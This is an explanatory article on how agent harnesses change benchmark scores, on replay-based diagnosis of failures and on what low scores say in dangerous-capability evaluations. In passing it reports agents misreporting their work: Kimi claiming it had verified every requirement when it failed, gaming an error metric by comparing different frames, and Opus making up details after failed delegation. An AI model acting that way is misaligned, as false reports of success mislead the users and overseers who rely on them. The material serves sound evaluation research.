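The scores below come from *When Agents Fail*, an October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They are the percentages of tasks solved on LOCA-Bench, a benchmark of office tasks that involve a lot of reading.

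| Model | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 12.67 | 87.00 | 49.84 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.00 | 36.33 | 25.67 |
| Average | 13.84 | 61.67 | 37.75 |

MiniMax's average is about 12.1 points above the overall average of 37.75, and Codex CLI's is about 23.9 points above it. If the two effects simply added, the predicted score for MiniMax in Codex CLI would be 37.75 + 12.1 + 23.9 = 73.75. The actual score was 87.00, so the interaction is +13.25 points.

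Moving from Pi to Codex therefore raised MiniMax's score by 74 points but Qwen's by only 21. Which model does better also depends on the harness. Qwen led by 2.3 points in Pi, which could be chance, and MiniMax led by 51 in Codex.

The size of an interaction depends on which other models and harnesses are in the table. With two models and two harnesses, all four interactions have the same size, so they can't show whether MiniMax suits Codex unusually well or suits Pi unusually badly. In the full study's larger table, MiniMax's interaction is +23.9 with Codex and −16.2 with Pi, so it suits Codex unusually well and Pi unusually badly.

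### What LOCA-Bench tests

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) varies how much an agent has to read without changing its task. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and from emails, matches each exam to a course and enters them all in a spreadsheet. The researchers can add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails while keeping the instructions the same. They measure a task's size by the number of tokens it would take to read everything relevant. Sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 tasks at each size. The agent gets credit only if the final state of the files and applications is exactly right.

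Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% on the smallest tasks to 14.7% on the largest, and GPT-5.2's fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. Some failures looked like forgetting. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and concluded that none existed.

These scores came from a simple harness with rolling truncation, so they don't measure the models alone. For tasks of 128,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues also added features to the harness one at a time:

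| Added feature | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| A running notice of how much context is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| A memory tool | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

With the last feature, the model writes a program that calls the tools, processes their output and returns only the final result, so most of the raw output never enters the context. This feature helped every model. The notice about remaining context raised Gemini's score by 12 points and seems to have hurt DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's drop was only five tasks.

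A more elaborate harness can also lower a model's score. Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in the simple harness and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which lets the model delegate work to helpers. On tasks involving the course website, Opus started many helpers without giving them the tools they needed, had to redo the work itself, and eventually made up some of the details.

### The study of 52,168 trajectories

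Zhang and colleagues ran four models, none of them a current flagship, in four harnesses. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The harnesses were Codex CLI, Pi CLI, OpenCode and DeepAgents, which is from the makers of LangChain. Each combination attempted every task in six benchmarks four times, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed two benchmarks because it can't process images. Including some extra conditions and two companies' own pairings of model and harness, the study produced 52,168 trajectories.

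An adapter gave every harness the same tasks, permissions and limits but didn't change any harness's prompts, context management or error handling. The study therefore compares whole harnesses and can't show which part of a harness made the difference.

Besides the usual scores, the researchers measured a valid completion rate:

VCR = (attempts that ended normally and left a result the benchmark could score) / (all attempts)

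A run can complete validly even if its result is incorrect. In the timeout example, an agent that reports success while the test still fails has completed validly, while one that fixes the test and then crashes has not. The distinction matters in practice because 25 runs on hard SWE-bench tasks solved the problem but ended abnormally.

Codex CLI succeeds on LOCA-Bench partly because more of its attempts complete validly. In 300 attempts with Kimi, Codex had 6 runtime errors, OpenCode had 120, Pi had 156 and DeepAgents had 251. Most of the errors in the other harnesses were timeouts. With MiniMax, 98.00% of attempts completed validly in Codex, but only 39.67% did in Pi.

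But timeouts explain only part of the difference. MiniMax solved at most about 32% of the tasks it validly completed in Pi, against roughly 89% in Codex. DeepSeek completed validly about 98% of the time in both harnesses, yet it scored 29.00% in Pi and 50.67% in Codex.

The study's appendix points to differences in how the harnesses select context, handle tool results and decide when to stop, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test these separately. Codex may have kept more of the raw tool output out of the context. That would fit the results for DeepSeek, which used 86% fewer tokens per attempt in Codex than in Pi. It fits less well with the results for MiniMax, which used nearly as many tokens in Codex (3.1 million) as in Pi (3.5 million).

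Codex's advantage on LOCA-Bench did not carry over to other tasks. These are Kimi's scores on LOCA-Bench and on the 45 SWE-bench tasks that should take a developer at least an hour:

| Harness | LOCA-Bench | SWE-bench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 54.00% | 10.56% |
| Pi CLI | 34.33% | 42.22% |
| OpenCode | 27.67% | 48.89% |
| DeepAgents | 8.33% | 15.56% |

Codex was Kimi's best harness on one benchmark and its worst on the other. Model rankings also changed with the harness. On the same SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek scored 36.11% and MiniMax 30.56% in Codex, but in OpenCode MiniMax led with 62.78% to DeepSeek's 32.22%.

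OpenCode was the safest single harness to use for every model. Averaged over the benchmarks, models in OpenCode scored about 87% of what they achieved in their best harness, counting only valid completions. The next best harness, Pi, reached 77%. OpenCode stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark.

### Kimi's clean but unsuccessful runs

The strangest results came from Kimi on ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work that lasts several working days and awards partial credit:

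| Harness | Score out of 100 | Valid completion | Attempts with a gap between intention and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100.00% | 6.75% |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99.25% | 40.50% |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.25% | 0% |
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88.00% | 0% |

The OpenCode runs show that Kimi could do much of the work. Someone who saw only the Codex runs would find no crashes or timeouts and would probably conclude that it couldn't.

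Zhang and colleagues audited the trajectories for one possible cause, which they call an action-realization gap. Kimi's reasoning would describe an action it was about to take, but the same response contained no tool call or visible text. To a user, the agent would seem to have forgotten what it was about to do.

These gaps occurred only in Codex and Pi, the two harnesses where Kimi scored badly, but they explain little of its low scores. Within each harness, attempts with a gap scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. Even in Pi, where 40.5% of attempts had a gap, removing that difference would raise the average by only about half a point, compared with the 58 points separating Pi from OpenCode.

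Kimi used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in Pi and 173,000 in Codex, compared with 3.2 million in OpenCode and 9.7 million in DeepAgents. In Pi and Codex, it evidently stopped after doing very little. Its best score in four attempts at each task was barely higher than its average, so almost every attempt must have earned the same small amount of credit, perhaps for things an agent gets right by leaving them alone.

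The reason Kimi stopped is still unknown. The researchers note that success in Pi and Codex depended more on whether the model consistently followed the expected action format. Kimi's stopping would be a harness fault if the harness misread valid requests, or a model limit that OpenCode somehow avoided if Kimi had everything it needed and still ended its turn.

### Reversals among newer models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, crossed five more recent models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two models scored:

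| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The company's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

GPT led by 19 tasks in Pi, while Claude led by only five in OpenHands. With one counted run per task, Claude's lead could be chance, but the harness clearly made a large difference to how the two models compared.

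Models did not always score highest in their own company's harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT did not get its highest score in Codex on any of them. Spending more did not lead to better results either. GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored eight points lower.

Li and colleagues read matched trajectories to find out why the same harness could suit one model and not another. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a command for an image editor that left the program waiting indefinitely for input. In Pi, whose command line has no default time limit, the command never returned, and the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same kind of command also hung, but the harness stopped it after 300 seconds and notified the model. Kimi K3 then found the mistake on its own and finished the task.

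The Pi run isn't evidence that Kimi can't recover from such a mistake, because Kimi received no indication that anything was wrong. GPT was less exposed to the problem because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi.

OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. That looks like a Step Loop, and the repetition was Kimi's mistake. But Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

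Some of the failures began as serving faults, not as problems with the model or the harness's design. In 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in Pi, an error in the provider's stream cut a response short, and the benchmark counted the run as a failure if Pi didn't recover. The researchers attribute these failures to the harness's lack of resilience.

Kimi still showed many model limits in openJiuwen, its best harness. It failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks there, and in 35 of those failures it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task required it to match a game console's video output exactly. Kimi reduced the measured error to zero by comparing different frames, but the output it submitted was still wrong.

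### Studies that found smaller effects

Other comparisons found that the harness mattered less. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly larger than chance would explain. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

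The number of tokens used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. OpenCode tended to idle in a loop or run out of time, and OpenHands tended to fail at verification or reach its turn limit. Someone who had seen only one harness might easily have blamed the model for these failures.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader study, testing ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

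Stronger models' scores varied less across harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76 between average score and variation (−0.67 without Qwen). But average scores include partial credit, and the harness still affected whether the agent finished the whole job. GLM-5.3's average score varied by 8.5 points, while the share of tasks it earned full credit on varied by 13.5 points.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tried it on another. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the rate of full credit by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. This small gain suggests that many apparent advantages of pairing a model with a particular harness in a table of scores won't hold up on new tasks. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of the differences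 in the table are noise.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, though only some benchmarks had more than one harness. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Purpose-built harnesses beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are well out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how much help a current model would need from its harness.

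METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before the harness carries one out.

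The vendors' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly redrew its tasks at random and recalculated the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR also checked for faults that could have hidden a difference. It read the runs where a vendor's harness had done much worse and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It also raised Opus's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

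This is good evidence against a huge gap but weak evidence against a moderate one, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The comparison also wasn't fully crossed, since neither model ran in the other vendor's harness. In METR's preliminary runs with its own two harnesses, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

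### Whether harnesses matter more when the context overflows

The results may conflict because a harness has little to do on a short task but must choose what to keep on a long one. Zhang and colleagues ran all 16 combinations on four benchmarks, and their results give this explanation some support. The table shows the gap between the best and worst averages on each benchmark, calculated from their scores.

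| Benchmark | Between harnesses | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench | 41.6 points | 15.9 points |
| SWE-bench, hard tasks | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| VitaBench | 2.9 | 20.5 |

LOCA-Bench, which gives agents 256,000 tokens of material, has by far the largest harness effect. VitaBench has the smallest. It consists of conversations with a simulated customer, and the agent may use only the business's own tools, which leaves a harness fewer ways to help or hinder. Harness-Bench also fits the pattern. Its trajectories averaged about 22,000 tokens, and the harnesses didn't have to shorten anything below 200,000 tokens.

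But these benchmarks differ in many ways besides length. Much of the harness effect on the hard SWE-bench tasks came from runs that crashed or left no usable patch. The reversal between Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench 4 probably had little to do with overflow either, because OpenHands had a million-token window and never compacted. In openJiuwen, compression ran in only one of Kimi's 63 tasks.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. On AgentSkillOS, agents choose from a library of written skills and produce a document or other file. When the library grew from 200 skills to 900, MiniMax's score fell from 93.49 to 64.08 in OpenCode but rose from 85.39 to 89.98 in Pi. Qwen's best harness also changed from OpenCode to Pi. However, the gap between the best and worst harness grew for only one of the three models, so the larger library didn't consistently make the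 choice of harness more important.

None of these studies ran several models in several harnesses at different task sizes to see whether the harness effect grows once the material no longer fits in the context window. Somebody could do this with LOCA-Bench, which already has the same tasks in seven sizes.

### Fixing the harness or disclosing it

Several groups want leaderboards to stop treating agent scores as if they measured models alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a valid comparison of models either runs every model in the same harness or deliberately varies the harness and reports how much the scores change. The second method would need at least two models and two harnesses.

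In either case, they want each score to come with a Harness Card that lists the harness's tools, context limits, compaction rules, retry policy, checks, permissions and logs. With such a card, the truncation rule in the original ARC-AGI-3 harness would have been visible from the start.

Their own experiment tested three similar models on 100 SWE-bench tasks, in a minimal harness and two increasingly capable ones. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. They calculate that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

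That ratio reflects what they chose to compare. They picked models with nearly equal scores, and the minimal harness lacked even basic retries. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but some of the leads were half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The experiment still shows that a harness can matter more than the choice among similar models. VitaBench shows the opposite case.

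Each proposal has a cost:

- A locked harness is cheap and makes scores comparable, but its design will suit some models better than others. It also hides any improvement that comes from a better harness.
- Disclosure leaves developers free to use the best harness they have, but it doesn't stop them from trying many harnesses and reporting the most flattering one. A card also can't describe compaction that happens out of sight on the provider's servers.
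- A crossed comparison is the most informative, but the bill grows with every model and harness. HAL cost about $40,000, and its team skipped Opus 4.1 on one benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000.

Shared software can reduce the work of running these comparisons, though not the price of the model calls. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* introduces AlphaDiana, a system that standardises budgets, scoring and logs so that researchers can swap models and harnesses more easily.

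Separating a model from its harness is artificial when a company is choosing an agent, because people will use the two together. But a leaderboard that ranks models needs evidence that the ranking holds when the harness changes.

### What a low score says about dangerous capabilities

When an evaluator tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, a faulty harness can make the model look safer than it is. A score in one harness sets only a lower limit on what the model can do:

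A(m) ≥ max_h S_mh

A(m) is the model's success rate in the best possible harness, and the right-hand side is its highest rate in any harness the evaluator tried. Apart from sampling luck, trying more harnesses can raise this lower limit but not reduce it. For Kimi on ClawMark, trying OpenCode as well as Codex raises it from 12 to 70.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and lead evaluators to underestimate a model. An update to OpenAI's API broke several of their harnesses. In three of their benchmarks, agents hit obstacles such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in about 40% of failed tasks.

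Averages can also hide a capability. MiniMax in OpenCode solved 62.78% of the hard SWE-bench tasks on an average attempt, but 82.22% at least once in four attempts. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

A low score shows that this model, in this harness and with this budget, rarely completed these tasks. It becomes better evidence of a model limit if the model also fails in several other harnesses, including the one its developer trained it for, and if a larger budget doesn't help. The evaluator should also read the failed runs to check that the tools worked and that the model received their results. METR's comparison included most of these checks.

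For this reason, evaluators don't rely on scores alone. When METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk, it also considered the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about the model's capabilities and how well the tests had elicited them. The judgement still depends partly on trusting OpenAI.

A low score is most reassuring if nobody can change the harness, as with a finished product that a company runs on its own servers. It is less reassuring for an open-weight model such as Kimi, because anyone can build a better harness after the evaluation.

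## Finding the cause of a failure or a decline

Comparing models across harnesses shows how much the model and the harness each matter on average, but not why a particular agent repeated a step. To find that out, an engineer has to resend the request that led to the mistake with different contents and see whether the mistake still happens. A decline across a whole product requires a wider search, because many things may have changed at about the same time.

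### Testing one failed run

The test has six steps:

1. Save the exact request. The log needs everything the harness sent on the call that went wrong, including instructions, tool descriptions, messages, tool results and reasoning blocks, plus the model version and settings. The conversation on the user's screen won't do, because it may contain text that the harness never sent.
2. Look for the fact the model needed. Check whether it is in the request, whether it is intact and whether the model could read it.
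3. Replay the unchanged request at least 20 times and count how often the mistake recurs. Decide in advance what counts as the mistake, and don't carry out the tool calls that the model asks for.
4. Restore the missing fact in its original wording and place, then replay the request the same number of times.
5. As a control, put irrelevant text of the same kind and length where the fact was, and replay again.
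6. Compare the three counts.

Many harnesses make even the first step difficult. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen and colleagues examined the development records of 30 open-source agents and found logging flaws in nearly all of the agents.

The original wording matters because a clearer version can fix failures that the original would not, as in Feng and colleagues' test of a personal assistant. The apparent source matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which a model explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared in messages from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same claims appeared in its own reasoning. An engineer should therefore restore a tool result as a tool result, not as a note from the user.

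The control is necessary because adding any text lengthens the context and shifts whatever comes after it, which alone might stop the agent from repeating itself. If the context is already full, the engineer can make room by removing the same irrelevant passage from every version. Alternating between the versions reduces the risk that a serving fault affects only one of them.

### A worked example

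Suppose the harness in the timeout example deleted the record of step 12 before step 32. The engineer saves the request from step 32 and counts a replay as an error if the model proposes a longer timeout without giving a new reason. All the numbers here are invented:

| Version of the request | Replays with the error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 of 20 |
| Record of step 12 restored | 3 of 20 |
| Record of an unrelated command, same length | 15 of 20 |

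The control had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the content of the restored record. Restoring it lowered the error rate by 60 percentage points compared with the control. With only 20 replays of each version, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 77 points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. The failure is therefore mainly a harness fault, although the three remaining errors show that the model sometimes fails to use the record even when it has it.

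Suppose that in another run the request from step 32 already contained the full record of step 12, and the error still recurred in 14 of 20 replays. There is nothing to restore, so this is a model limit. The engineer can learn more by deleting the record and replaying the request. If the error then recurs in 19 of 20 replays, the model made some use of the record, but if it recurs in 14 again, the model probably did not use it.

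Other results are possible when the record was missing from the original request. These counts, also invented, are out of 20:

| Unchanged | Fact restored | Irrelevant text | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 16 | A model limit, although the harness did lose the fact |
| 16 | 4 | 5 | Any added text stops the error, so there is no sign that the fact mattered |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | The error is too rare to diagnose with 20 replays |

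Fewer replays would often be inconclusive. *Beyond Skill Evolution* automated this kind of test, with at most five samples of each version. Even four errors against one would be weak evidence with five samples of each version, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

### Continuing the run after the change

Replaying one request shows only how the change affects the model's next action. To find out whether the change would have made the whole task succeed, the engineer has to restore the context, the files and the programs that were running, then let the agent continue.

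If the mistake has already changed the files, it is better to resume from just before it took effect than to restore only the context. Suppose the agent forgot to put the timeout back to 5 seconds and then wrote more code that relied on the longer timeout. Restoring the forgotten plan at that point would give the model a history that could not have led to those files.

A saved copy can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the model with a program that always followed the same rules, so any difference had to come from the environment. The copies passed a check that they were identical, but the resumed runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of them at the 20% rate.

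The copies did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. All the copies of a state started from the same wrong position, so they matched one another exactly, and only a comparison with the original run exposed the problem. Once the researchers saved that position too, every resumed run matched the original. The final scores did not differ in any version of the experiment, so an engineer who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed the fault.

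An engineer may be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model is on a company's servers, because the same request can produce different outputs even at settings meant to prevent this. The engineer then has to compare success rates over many runs.

### What an outsider cannot check

Hidden reasoning limits this test. An outsider can't read an encrypted reasoning block, so they can't check whether the model stated the fact clearly or remove a single sentence from the block. They also can't write a replacement for a block that the harness failed to save.

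Even the saved request may differ from what the model received, because the provider's server can edit the history after the request arrives, as it did in the Claude Code bug. Only the provider can examine the final input.

When the provider compacts the history where the developer can't see it, the developer may still be able to test the effect if the harness saved the full history and it still fits in the context window. The developer can run one set of replays with the compacted history and another with the original. A large difference in the results would show that compaction contributed to the failure, but not which missing detail was responsible.

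Asking the model what happened at step 12 is easier but less reliable. If the model answers correctly, the information survived in some form, but the model might not have used it without being asked. A wrong answer could come from compaction or from poor recall.

### Sorting failures by reading transcripts

Replaying every failure is expensive, so researchers often have a person or a model read the transcripts and label each failure. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* for agents that carried out research projects from the first idea to the final report. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks, which produced 800 trajectories averaging 92 steps. Experts read samples and listed 45 failure patterns, including drifting away from the goal. A judge agent then inspected the logs, code, data and reports and labelled all 800 trajectories.

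To test the judge, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 trajectories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 failures as "harness" or "model", each chooses "harness" 80% of the time, and they agree on 88. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

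The judge's kappa was 0.75 for the individual patterns and 0.83 for four broader groups of causes. A single call to a model that saw only the transcript scored 0.53 and 0.62. This is good evidence that access to the agent's files helps a judge label failures as an expert would. The figures may be somewhat inflated, because the experts had also refined the list of patterns on the same 50 trajectories.

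But a high kappa doesn't show that the labels identify the true cause. Suppose two experts read a log that contains step 12, and both conclude that the model ignored the result of that step. Their kappa could be 1 even if the harness had deleted step 12 from the model's context. The label "goal drift" likewise describes what the agent did without establishing whether the goal was still in its context.

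Fei and colleagues nevertheless attribute the failures mainly to the models, which they say don't adequately check and revise their own work. Their main reason is that the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. They say that running one model in several harnesses helps to separate the two causes, but they ran each model in only one. Six ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. The shared patterns could come from a weakness common to the models, or from something the harnesses or the tasks have in common. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a better harness would solve the problem.

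Counting labels can also mislead when most of the cases tested fall under one label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in a collection of attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of all the test cases used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that it is the most dangerous. Similarly, a study that finds most forgetting after compaction may simply have used long tasks, where compaction is more common.

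Judges also struggle to identify the step that went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best methods find it only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Chen and colleagues' system, HarnessFix, uses failed runs to find and repair flaws in a harness. One of its models converts each run into a series of linked steps and matches them to the harness's code and prompts. Another traces the failure back to the steps that seem responsible and groups similar failures together. The system then proposes a limited repair and accepts it only if it reduces the problem on separate tasks without causing too many new failures.

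In one example, an agent read that a payment request needed the recipient's email address, then sent the request without it. The application rejected the request, but the harness hid the error and recorded the step as a success, so the agent declared the task finished. A user could easily think the agent had forgotten the instructions. Leaving out the address was the model's mistake if the instructions were still in its context. Hiding the error was a harness fault, because it left the model with no reason to try again.

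With GPT-5 mini, the repairs raised success rates by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on GAIA, from 43.3% to 61.7%. The repairs helped on tasks the system hadn't used to develop them, but this doesn't prove that each diagnosis was correct, because a repair can also compensate for a weak model. GPT-5 mini is old, and a current model might gain less.

Li and colleagues' system also revises a harness after studying failed runs. They tested it with and without replay on 46 long command-line tasks. The full system scored 44.8%, and the version without replay scored 41.1%. The version without replay did slightly better on the 20 tasks it had learned from (48.6% against 47.0%) but worse on the 26 new ones (35.3% against 43.1%). Perhaps replay rejected explanations that fitted the original failures only by coincidence. But each score comes from one attempt per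 task, so the evidence is weak.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to grade diagnoses. A model reads a failed run in the simulated back office of an online shop, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The system restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. The score for a diagnosis is:

ρ = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

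Replaying the original action is the control, used to subtract the successes the agent would have had on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations of each kind and kept only the 62 failures that the agent rarely escaped on its own. Grok 4.7 had the highest average gain of the 13 models, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

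Canale and Soulis's method is also harder to game than matching expert labels. They cite earlier research showing that always blaming the last step gives the expected answer 67 to 96% of the time on existing test sets. When they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

However, their score doesn't separate harness faults from model limits, because it tests a change of action and not a change of context. Suppose an agent overlooked a memo, and the diagnosis is to open the memo again. Reopening it could repair the run whether the harness had deleted the memo's text or the model had ignored it, so the engineer would still need to examine the original request and run a restoration test.

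### The Codex investigation of October 2025

A user who notices that an agent has become worse usually has no saved request to replay, and the company may have changed several things at once. OpenAI faced this problem in the autumn of 2025, when complaints about Codex increased after it released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. The company saw no decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics, but it assigned a team to investigate full time. Tibo (2025) reported the results on behalf of the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

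The team first reduced the number of possible causes by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for different users. All OpenAI employees moved to the setup that customers used. The same precaution might have helped Anthropic find the Claude Code bug sooner. A new feedback command also let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

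The team then tested one explanation after another:

| Possible cause | How OpenAI tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ran evaluations on each type and looked for links between hardware and how many users kept using Codex | Some older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them |
| Changes to the model's input | Compared the raw tokens that months of different API versions sent to the model | Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
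| Codex version | Ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards | No decline, and version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens |
| Prompt changes and web search | Ran evaluations of each | No decline |
| Token sampling | Examined the code that restricts which tokens the model can produce | A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Compaction | Examined user feedback and ran evaluations | Performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose |

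Comparing raw tokens is a particularly good test because it shows exactly what reached the model. It rules out a harmful change in how OpenAI's API encoded the requests, but not a fault in what Codex included in them. The evaluations of Codex versions could detect such a fault, but only if it occurred during the test tasks. They would probably miss a bug that affects only sessions resumed after a long break, for instance. Tibo gives no scores or numbers of runs, so it's unclear how large a decline the tests could have missed.

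The finding about compaction could explain why users noticed a decline even if no version of Codex had become worse, because sessions were using compaction more often. OpenAI did not publish its own numbers, but in an invented example, agents succeed in 80% of sessions without compaction and 60% of sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 74%, although neither the model nor the compaction method has changed.

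The team changed Codex to avoid summarizing earlier summaries, and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can reduce accuracy. But sessions with many compactions also tend to involve longer and harder tasks. Tibo doesn't say whether the evaluations kept the task the same while varying the number of compactions, so harder tasks could explain some of the decline.

The team also found two behaviours that a user could mistake for forgetting. After failing to apply a change to a file, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which could leave it missing if something interrupted the agent. The model also retried slow tasks with longer and longer timeouts. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be very persistent, so an agent that keeps extending a timeout may still remember its earlier attempts.

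OpenAI found no single large fault. Tibo attributes the complaints to "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and several smaller problems. That fits the evidence he presents, but he doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed, so the team may have missed a larger cause.

### Testing new versions of a harness

Harnesses change so often that a user may not know which version produced a failure. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. By comparison, Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. Many of the harness releases were previews. Only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable, but that is still about three every two weeks, and many harnesses update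 automatically.

To measure the effect of these changes, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 versions of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They ran the model on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study. Each version attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no clear upward or downward trend. But average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the newer versions called the model 18% more often. Each call resent the growing history, so the extra calls added many tokens.

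The researchers attribute the ups and downs in the solve rate to changes in the harness, because the first and second runs gave similar results overall. But the two runs had different results on 12.3% of the individual tasks. At that rate, chance would typically move a version's score by about 2.5 points. If all 35 versions had been equally good, their scores would still have spread over about 10 points, compared with 16 in the study. The harness probably affected the solve rate, but much of the variation between neighbouring versions could be noise.

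The ten-minute limit on each task may also have affected the results, because a version that made more calls could fail by running out of time even if its answers were no worse. The model was also weak, and a strong current model might respond differently to the same changes.
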